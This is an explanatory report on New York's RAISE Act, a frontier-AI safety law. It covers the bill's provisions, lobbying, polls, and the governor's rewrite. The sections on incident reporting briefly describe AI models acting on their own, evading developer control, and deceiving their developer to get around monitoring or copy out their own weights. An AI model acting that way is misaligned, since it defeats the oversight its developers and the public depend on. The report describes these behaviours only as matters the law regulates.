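# Lobbying and public debate over New York's RAISE Act

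## What the bill required and how New York decides on a bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It requires the companies that build these models to publish a plan for preventing severe harm and to report dangerous incidents to the state. The state legislature passed the act in June 2025 (the June bill). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite most of it the following year. The rewritten version (the amended act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June bill was stricter in most respects than the amended act, and much of the fight was over the differences between them.

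### Frontier models and the case for rules

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called model weights, until its output improves. The computing for a single model can cost more than $100 million, which few companies can afford. Legislators who want to regulate only those companies often use computing power as the cutoff.

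Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists 17 co-sponsors for Bores. Gounardes had 12, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

The sponsors argued that the bill would fill a gap in the law. Many large AI companies had promised to write safety plans, but no statute required them to, and a company under competitive pressure could drop the promise. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill to a rule on seatbelts and airbags. As evidence of the danger, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and a loss of human control over AI systems. He also cited OpenAI's finding, from its own testing, that its latest model could help experts plan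 how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices.

On the Senate floor he put it more strongly. According to the transcript of the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), he told his colleagues that the technology was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. That goes further than OpenAI's finding, which was about helping an expert with planning, not making a weapon. He also said he was not talking about chatbots, but that distinction is loose because ChatGPT and Gemini run on frontier models.

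### Whom the June bill covered

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had two definitions of a frontier model. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. Developers were to price that computing at average published US cloud rates and count only the final training run, leaving out salaries, failed attempts and earlier experiments.

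The other definition covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* says this matters because developers often use distillation to make the cheaper versions of their flagship models, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling a model from ChatGPT.

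The duties fell on a "large developer", a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Anyone who had trained a model under the main definition had already spent that much, so the total mattered mainly for companies that only distilled models. A company that spent $6 million on a single distilled model stayed outside the bill. Universities were exempt for academic research. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the duties too, so training a model in one firm and selling it to another would not avoid them.

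The bill applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState expected the word "operating" to create a de facto national standard, since a company that offers its model across the country also offers it in New York.

### Critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill referred back to one term. "Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, which a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. Size alone was not enough. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

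- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

If another person used the model to cause harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it.

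In the Assembly debate, Jacob Blumencranz asked whether the threshold for critical harm would exclude a case where a model brought down a plane with 87 passengers but include one where the plane carried 110. Bores replied that existing law already dealt with liability after a disaster, and that the threshold was meant to mark out the extreme cases developers had to plan for in advance. He accepted that any number is a choice. Another member, Brian Maher, asked whether someone who sorted a list of names in a spreadsheet could be liable for discrimination. Bores said no, because a spreadsheet is nowhere near the computing threshold and the bill contained nothing about bias. The bill didn't cover deepfakes or lost jobs either.

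### What a large developer had to do

Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to write and put into practice a safety protocol. This document had to describe:

- the protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm;
- the cybersecurity that would keep others, including sophisticated attackers, from stealing or misusing the model;
- the tests for dangerous abilities, including whether the model could evade its developer's control or help to create another frontier model.

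It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and public safety, and send a copy to the state's attorney general and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those two offices could ask for a fuller version, in which the developer could redact only what federal law required it to. The developer also had to keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and review the protocol every year.

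Besides publishing a plan, developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place, and they could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" covered both public release and a company's own use of its model for anything except training, evaluation or compliance with the law. The sponsors did not define "unreasonable", so the developer would judge the risk first, and a court would decide if the attorney general disagreed.

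Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Any critical harm counted as an incident. Four other events counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. Tricking a model into swearing, for example, would not have met that test. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a plain description.

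Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and private citizens gained no new right to sue. Civil penalties depended on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. Ten million dollars is at most a tenth of what any covered company had already spent on computing. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which may have been a more serious threat than a fine to a company about to launch a product.

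### What fell out before the vote

The bill that passed did not require outside audits. An earlier version did, but the sponsors dropped the requirement shortly before the vote. Plural Policy's *S 6953*, a legislative tracker, dates the final version to 9 June 2025, three days before the vote, and the previous version to 3 June. A comparison of the two shows that the sponsors gave up a good deal in those six days.

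| Subject | Print of 3 June | Print of 9 June, which passed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | A third party audits compliance every year, and the developer publishes the report with redactions | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees may report serious risks; retaliation costs up to $10,000 per employee | None |
| Before training | A company about to become a large developer must first write a safety protocol | None |
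| Corporate structure | Courts may look past affiliates that a company set up to avoid liability | None |
| Distilled models | Every model distilled from a frontier model counts | Only those with more than $5 million of computing |
| Harm by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if also foreseeable and preventable |

MultiState judged that amendments had removed two of the bill's four main requirements, leaving the safety plan and the incident reports. One change was less favourable to the companies: the New York State Senate print of 3 June sent incident reports only to the homeland security division, while the final text also sent them to the attorney general. But without an auditor, the state would have depended largely on what the companies wrote down, on incident reports and on any questions the attorney general asked.

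### Why passage did not settle the matter

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, described intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies before the vote. The Senate voted first and passed the bill 58 to 1, with Jeremy Cooney of Rochester the only opponent. The Assembly then took up the Senate's bill in place of Bores's matching one and passed it.

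The Senate's 58 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of conviction than the margin suggests. Senators were working quickly through a long calendar on the last day of the session. Nobody debated the bill, and only Gounardes spoke, to explain his vote. Just before that vote, a bill on a property tax exemption in Nassau County had passed by the same margin. The Assembly examined the RAISE Act much more closely, and Bores answered questions there for about 90 minutes.

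In New York, a bill does not go straight to the governor after both houses pass it, and the RAISE Act went through several further steps.

1. The legislature holds the bill until the governor's office asks for it. This is a custom, and no deadline runs in the meantime. The RAISE Act waited 180 days, until 9 December.
2. On delivery, the governor has ten days, leaving out Sundays, to sign or veto.
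3. Before that time runs out, the governor's staff may tell the sponsors what changes they want. The two sides bargain in private. The governor's leverage is the veto, since sponsors who refuse may lose the bill and have to pass it again.
4. If they agree, the governor signs the bill as it stands, and the sponsors promise to pass the changes in the next session. New Yorkers call the follow-up law a chapter amendment, because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

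Hochul has used chapter amendments heavily. Counts range from one bill in seven to one in three, and the higher figure comes from Bores. Many of these amendments make small repairs, but the New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* lists this one as repealing the whole RAISE Act article and replacing it with a new one.

Under this method, the law on the books differs for a time from the law that everyone has agreed on. The text Hochul signed carried a penalty of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The sponsors' announcement that day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), gave the figure as $3 million because it described the agreed version. The June bill was to take effect 90 days after signing, in March 2026, so the chapter amendment also had to change the starting date.

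The June vote shifted the contest from the legislature to Governor Hochul. Until then, opponents had needed to win over a majority in at least one house. Afterwards, Hochul alone could sign the bill, veto it or reopen negotiations on every clause, and legislators had no further vote until the bargaining was over. The 58-to-1 vote gave supporters no control over private talks about the wording. The long wait also allowed events elsewhere to influence the outcome. In September, California enacted SB 53, its own transparency law for frontier AI, and Hochul's office used that law almost word for word as its draft for New York.

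### Timeline

- **5 March 2025:** Bores's bill, A6453, begins in the Assembly, by the date in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.
- **27 March 2025:** Gounardes introduces the matching Senate bill, S6953.
- **9 June 2025:** The sponsors amend the bill for the last time, without the audit requirement.
- **12 June 2025:** Both houses pass it.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
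- **9 December 2025:** The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs it. It becomes Chapter 699 of the laws of 2025, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, a bill tracker's page.
- **2026:** The legislature passes the chapter amendment, which replaces the June text.
- **June 2026:** Bores stands in a Democratic primary for Congress.
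- **Late October 2026:** A bill to strengthen the law, known as RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), appears in the Senate.
- **1 January 2027:** The amended act takes effect.

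## Supporters, opponents and what the polls show

After the bill passed in June, most supporters asked Governor Hochul to sign it unchanged. Some opponents wanted a veto, while others would accept a law closer to California's SB 53. Anthropic criticised the June bill, but both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law Hochul signed.

### Supporters

In July 2025 nearly 40 AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter in favour of the bill. Hinton and Bengio helped develop the methods behind today's AI and now warn of its dangers. Their expertise is more relevant to whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe than to whether 72 hours is a sensible deadline for an incident report.

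AI safety groups such as the youth-led Encode backed the bill, as did campaigners against the power of large technology companies. Accountable Tech (2025) praised the requirement for a plan against bioweapons and automated crime. In November, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) signed a coalition letter arguing that government had failed to protect young people when social media arrived and now had a chance to do better with AI.

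Labour support came from Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of New York State employees. In the newspaper column *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) compared the bill to asbestos and lead inspections in construction. They based their case on public safety and did not discuss job losses, which the bill did not address.

*Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a supporter's December review of both camps, lists some less obvious allies. Eko, a campaign group, had bought a full-page advertisement. Dance/NYC, which represents dancers, and STOP Spying, which opposes surveillance, had urged people to contact Hochul. The writer saw no clear difference in the attention that posts for and against the bill received on the social network X.

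On 12 December 2025, a week before the signing, more than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether organised the letter. Field (2025) reported in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that the parents wanted her to sign the bill without changes.

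The parents overstated what the bill would do for children. In their letter, which The Tech Oversight Project published in full, they wrote that a company would have to hold back a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until it had fixed the problem. But the bill banned release only if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide would have fallen far below that threshold. The letter is good evidence that parents wanted AI companies regulated, but weaker evidence that they supported this bill's particular rules.

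San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that 73 of the 79 letters submitted to legislators backed the bill, and that its supporters included startups, venture capital firms, safety groups and independent experts. Legislators therefore heard from an organised and fairly varied group of supporters before they voted. The count doesn't measure public opinion, because people who write to legislators choose to do so, often when a campaign asks them to. It also gives every letter the same weight, whether one person or a dozen organisations signed it, and leaves out phone calls, private meetings and whatever people later sent to Hochul.

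### Opponents

Trade associations, venture capital firms and free-market think tanks made up most of the opposition. Several of them wrote to the legislature's leaders on 12 May 2025, a month before the vote, to express "profound concerns". The letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), responds to the bill as it stood before the sponsors' last amendments. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, also from R Street, lists nine signatories, including the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance and TechFreedom. The signatories feared that the bill would weaken New York's position in technology and cut consumers off from useful AI products.

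Once the bill had passed, several groups pressed Hochul for a veto:

- NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, wrote to her on 17 June. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, warned of a patchwork of state laws. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* adds that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and would force companies to speak, which raises a First Amendment problem.
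- The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, claimed that the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another signatory of the May letter, also called for a veto.
- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two California investors in startups, backed lobbying for a veto, as Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August.
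- The American Innovators Network, the coalition of startups and venture firms that Andreessen Horowitz backs, ran a veto campaign through American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*. It argued that many developers already followed safety protocols of their own, so the bill would only add bureaucracy.

In a memo that City & State reported before the vote, the network said that it supported rules for "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that this bill and others went much further. Some startups and investors, however, supported the bill.

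The AI Alliance, an association for open-source AI whose members include Meta and IBM, objected on different grounds. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, which makes later use hard to control. In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June, two days before the vote, the alliance said the bill would harm open-source developers and New York's position as a centre of AI (AI Alliance, 2025).

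Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, opposed the bill less absolutely. On 18 June Tech:NYC (2025) complained of heavy compliance costs, especially for startups and smaller companies, and said the bill "misses the mark". It did not explicitly ask for a veto, and it offered to work with policymakers on an AI framework. The complaint about startups is hard to reconcile with the bill's spending threshold.

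Once California enacted SB 53 in September, opponents had an enacted law they preferred to the New York bill, and they could ask Hochul to follow it instead of asking for a veto. By October the president of a technology industry association was asking her to move the bill closer to SB 53. In December, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) reported that unnamed AI companies and startups were urging major changes in the same direction. When Hochul signed, Tech:NYC thanked her and called the alignment with California "a positive step". The next day the Tech Oversight Project, which had organised the parents' letter against any changes, celebrated a victory over Big Tech. Both could claim a win because Hochul had signed the June text after the sponsors agreed to replace it.

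### The AI companies and the governor

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a position between the two camps. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns despite improvements. Clark had four main objections:

- Some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply.
- A company might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action.
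- The broad definition of a safety incident, with only 72 hours to report, could produce many needless reports.
- The state might impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which Clark called a real risk to smaller companies.

Clark asked for state rules that dealt narrowly with transparency, and ideally for a single national rule. He did not ask for a veto.

Bores answered that part of this was misleading. He wrote that the bill covered only a few very rich companies and that courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He added that New York's financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the first report on an AI incident could be short. He also defended the lack of a grace period, saying that a right to fix violations before any penalty would leave the attorney general almost powerless. Bores had the stronger argument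 about smaller companies, since the spending threshold excluded them. Clark was right that the bill did not guarantee companies a chance to correct a violation, and on that point the two men disagreed only about whether it should.

Clark's request for a narrow transparency law helps explain why Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 a few months later. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and praised the bill's exemptions for startups. The June version of the RAISE Act went further by banning the deployment of unreasonably risky models. San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly.

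OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, preferred a single federal standard too. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support at the signing and told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the combination "a big step in the right direction". Lehane was praising New York's alignment with California, so his comment is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of the June bill.

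Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores. The Tech Oversight Project described his support as personal. His donations do not establish OpenAI's policy, although they may make the company's public support for regulation less convincing. In contrast, Andreessen Horowitz itself backed both the super PAC and the lobbying for a veto.

Google and Meta do not appear to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act. But in June 2025, Transformer cited a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium could have blocked the New York law without either company arguing against its contents. Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill in a letter, though not every member necessarily agreed with it.

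Hochul gave both supporters and opponents some reason for hope. Bloomberg Law noted in August that she had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI and had not said whether she would sign the RAISE Act. That month she spoke of seeking a balance. In September she said it was hard when states had different rules, but also that many companies should be adopting such internal controls themselves. Even after she sent the sponsors a draft based on SB 53, her spokesperson Kristin Devoe told Axios that New York was leading with "common-sense laws to protect children, families, and consumers".

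### The Beacon Research poll

Supporters could also cite a Beacon Research poll of 1,002 registered New York voters, conducted online from 15 to 20 May 2025, which found 84% in favour of the RAISE Act and 8% against. Matthew Shelter, the head of the firm, announced the result on 9 June, three days before the vote. *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* (Shelter, 2025) reported support from 87% of Democrats, 82% of Republicans and 71% of unaffiliated voters. Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for passing the bill.

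The figure is less reliable than it looks. Shelter published the article as sponsored content without naming the sponsor, and he did not print the question. He also did not say whether he gave respondents any argument against the bill or asked if they had heard of it. These omissions matter because few voters follow individual state bills, so most respondents were probably reacting to a description they had just read.

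Shelter itself described the bill favourably, saying that companies would test their most advanced systems for catastrophic risks, such as disruption to the power grid, and add reasonable safeguards if they found serious threats. *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, a campaign petition on ThePetitionSite, uses almost the same words. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a survey by the advocacy group Economic Security Project Action, had given voters a similar description of a California AI bill the year before. If Beacon's question followed this pattern, respondents heard about the bill's benefits but not its possible costs.

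Two of Shelter's other results are also reasons for caution. Only 60% of voters thought the act would make families safer, so at least 24% of all respondents supported it without holding that view. The breakdown by race is stranger, because it is hard to reconcile with 84% support overall: 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. If the sample was 60% white, 15% Black and 15% Hispanic, those groups alone would contribute about 80 points, and support among the remaining tenth would have to be below 40% for the total to be 84%. That is possible, but an error in one of the published figures seems more likely.

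### Other polls

No other published poll seems to have asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act, but pollsters have asked voters elsewhere about similar bills. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. It published the results in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. In the summer of 2026, MassINC Polling Group asked Massachusetts voters about a package of rules for powerful AI models in a survey sponsored by Anthropic. It published the results in *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*.

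| Poll | Dates | Sample | Sponsor | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon, New York | 15–20 May 2025 | 1,002 registered voters, online | Not disclosed | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| AIPI, California | 9 July 2024 | 1,000 voters, online | AIPI | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| MassINC, Massachusetts | 23 June–1 July 2026 | 1,264 registered voters, by phone, text and online | Anthropic | 75% | 13% | 12% |

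These polls covered different states, years and subjects, so the gaps between their results cannot be attributed to wording alone. AIPI also asked voters whose arguments they agreed with, and 57% chose the supporters' while 16% chose the opponents', a wide lead but far short of Beacon's ten to one. AIPI found more support for separate safety requirements than for the bill as a whole. For example, 73% wanted mandatory testing for catastrophic risks, while 59% supported SB 1047. A short description of safety tests may therefore attract people who would hesitate to support a complete law.

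MassINC's poll is firmer evidence than Beacon's, since MassINC published its question and named its sponsor, Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because such rules would cover it and it supports transparency laws. In the poll, 70% of voters wanted Massachusetts to act without waiting for other states, and 66% wanted it to move before the federal government. Only 13% thought that AI companies should mostly enforce their own rules, while 33% preferred enforcement by the attorney general, as in New York's June bill.

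Fox News, which had no stake in a particular bill, found similar concern in a national poll. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of registered voters considered federal action on AI extremely or very urgent. That supports the case for regulation, but not necessarily for state laws, and many opponents of the RAISE Act also said they wanted a federal standard. Together, the polls make it very likely that most New York voters favoured safety rules for powerful AI. They do not establish that support was as high as 84%. Nor do they show whether voters preferred the June bill to a version closer to SB 53, since none of these pollsters asked that question.

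New Yorkers are more divided about AI itself. Siena Research Institute (2026) found that 43% of state residents thought its disadvantages were too great, 37% thought its advantages outweighed them, and 19% did not know. Siena surveyed 810 people from 3 to 14 March 2026, according to Newsday. Chance alone could produce a gap of about six points in a sample of that size. The share with no opinion on AI in general was more than twice the share with no opinion on the RAISE Act in Beacon's poll, which is another sign that many of Beacon's respondents based their answers on its description of the Act.

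Broad support also does not mean that the issue decides votes. Beacon reported that 64% of voters would be more likely to back a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, but that is easy to say when a pollster has just raised the subject. When Siena asked New York voters about their priorities in June 2026, 77% put affordability among their top two issues, according to WSHU's *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026). The AI question that drew attention in that poll was whether to pause data centre construction.

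## The lobbying campaign, the governor's rewrite and the 2026 primary

To win over Governor Hochul, opponents of the June bill hired lobbyists in Albany and bought ads urging New Yorkers to write to her. Supporters and opponents of the bill also raised money for her re-election. Far larger sums followed in 2026, when Bores ran for Congress, but by then he and Hochul had agreed on the law's wording.

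### Lobbyists and advertising

The American Innovators Network, a coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from October 2025, cites state records of the network's contracts with lobbying firms that year, which were worth more than $250,000. One firm, J Strategies, agreed to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and to organise online petitions and social media posts.

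The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act. These ads appeared more than 6 million times from late June. Its Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and $70,000 from the start of June to early August and appeared about 2 million times. Some offered voters a form letter to send to the governor. The totals for how often the ads appeared may include many showings to the same person.

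The contracts and ads add up to about $370,000. Transformer gave a more cautious total of at least $300,000. Part of the money was spent fighting other New York AI bills.

David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported in December that the network also sent bulk text messages. Gounardes joked to San Francisco Public Press that the texts blamed the bill for destroying rainbows, cookies and chocolate. Neither outlet said what the texts cost.

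The AI Alliance, the open-source association that had written to legislators in June, began running its own ads on Meta's platforms on 23 November. They warned that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the alliance spent between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Its members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked nine member institutions whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. The universities' membership is therefore poor evidence that they opposed the bill, which exempted their academic research.

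Large technology companies lobbied less publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. That suggests the bill mattered to them, but they may have wanted changes rather than a veto.

### Fundraisers for Hochul

Hochul was up for re-election in November 2026, and people on both sides of the dispute helped her raise money while the bill awaited her decision. On 3 October 2025 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant for AI experts and software engineers. It brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign, San Francisco Public Press reported, citing The New York Times.

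Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Conway also donated to Leading the Future, the super PAC that was attacking Bores. Neither San Francisco Public Press nor Dayen reported how much Conway and Tech:NYC raised for Hochul, so it is unclear which side raised more.

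Some of Dayen's unnamed sources suspected that Hochul had held the bill for months to collect as many donations as she could from both camps. Responding to a similar suggestion, her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". The fundraisers show that both sides had access to the governor, but there is no direct evidence that she traded any clause for a donation.

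### The governor's draft and the final deal

On 9 December, the day the bill reached her, Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that replaced its entire text with wording from SB 53. Two people who had read the draft described it to Issie Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. One of them saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, since the companies would already have to follow the same rules in California. However, New York's attorney general would also have been able to punish violations.

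The talks seemed to stall at first. Legislative leaders then won several changes before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Her signing memo asked for "certain clarifications", but the changes replaced the bill's entire text. Gounardes introduced the new text on 8 January 2026 as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). If the legislature had not passed it by 19 March, the June bill would have taken effect.

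The table compares the June bill and the amended act with press accounts of the governor's draft.

| Subject | June bill | Governor's draft | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | Main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates; a few duties for all frontier developers |
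| Release ban | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, including some events that have not yet caused harm | Within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm; within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | Up to $1 million for any violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
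| Models distilled from larger ones | Covered if their computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| New state office | None | None reported | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also got stricter wording for the safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas Hochul's draft would have required them to describe only how they approached them. Companies must also follow the framework they publish, and large developers that don't can be fined.

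The new office was the sponsors' largest gain. It can write rules, consider further reporting requirements and recommend changes to the law in annual reports that begin in 2028. Large developers must register with it every two years and pay its running costs. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

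Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was a first step, not the limit on regulation that some in the industry wanted. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from SB 53 matched California's wording by about 95%, and judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. That judgment may prove too harsh if the office uses its rulemaking power. But comparing the law with SB 53 also makes the sponsors' result look better than it was, because they had started from a stronger bill.

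The amended act is stricter than the June bill in a few places. For instance, its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while the June bill's threshold for critical harm was 100. Large developers must also send the office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

Critics overstated the effect of dropping the clause on distilled models. The clause would have reached a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek only if the company had passed the June bill's $100 million spending threshold, yet a source told Lapowsky that dropping it had "let China off the hook".

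### A lab without revenue

The June bill would have applied in full to a lab with no revenue that spent $300 million on computing for one model's final training run and used more than 10^26 operations.

Under the amended act the same lab is a "frontier developer" but not a "large" one. It must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments. The clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for the lab for breaching its duties.

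If the lab keeps the model to itself, it does not even have to publish the basic facts, because the amended act defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else. Transformer named Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example of a developer that trains large models without revenue. Such a lab takes on the full duties only in the calendar year after its revenue, including that of any affiliates, passes $500 million.

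The revenue test does have one advantage, because the price of computing tends to fall. The amended act covers a rich company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for $80 million, while the June bill's main definition would have excluded it.

### Stolen weights and reports before harm

Under the June bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, a developer whose model weights were stolen had to report the theft if there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt yet. Theft of a model that could help build a biological weapon would probably have met that test. San Francisco Public Press described this duty as unconditional, but it applied only if there was such evidence.

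The amended act requires no report of the same theft, because it counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, said the sponsors had written the June version to close this loophole in California's law. The sponsors accepted the loophole in the December deal.

Accounts differ on whether the amended act ever requires a report before harm. San Francisco Public Press wrote that the new definition applies only after harm has occurred, then allowed an exception for incidents that pose a catastrophic risk. The definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a copy of the statute checked in November 2026, settle the matter. They list four kinds of critical safety incident:

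- access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone is hurt. The clause excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. It also applies only if the developer judges that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a disaster on the scale the act defines, so a company could dismiss a worrying episode as too minor to report. A model deceiving its developer to copy out its own weights might qualify, but an ordinary theft of the weights by hackers would not.

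The 24-hour rule does not close the gap because, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it applies only to what already counts as a critical safety incident. The summaries of internal risk may give the state some early warning, but only about a company's own use of its models.

### Did lobbying cause the rewrite?

The best evidence that lobbying influenced Hochul's rewrite is that companies and trade groups had asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and her draft copied it. Gounardes also said that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations. He took part in those talks, so his account deserves weight, but outside pressure is also a convenient explanation for concessions that he accepted.

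The timing is less persuasive. San Francisco Public Press reported that the American Innovators Network spent $100,000 on digital advertising in the weeks before the December deadline, but Transformer had already reported that spending in October. Leading the Future released its first attack ad against Bores the same week as the governor's draft. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. The ad probably came too late to shape the draft, though the group's plans against Bores had been public since November.

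Hochul had other reasons to choose SB 53. California had enacted it in September, so she had a finished text from another large Democratic state, and she had already complained about differing state rules. President Trump was also threatening an executive order against state AI laws that week, and some people had suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. A law that matched California's may have looked easier to defend.

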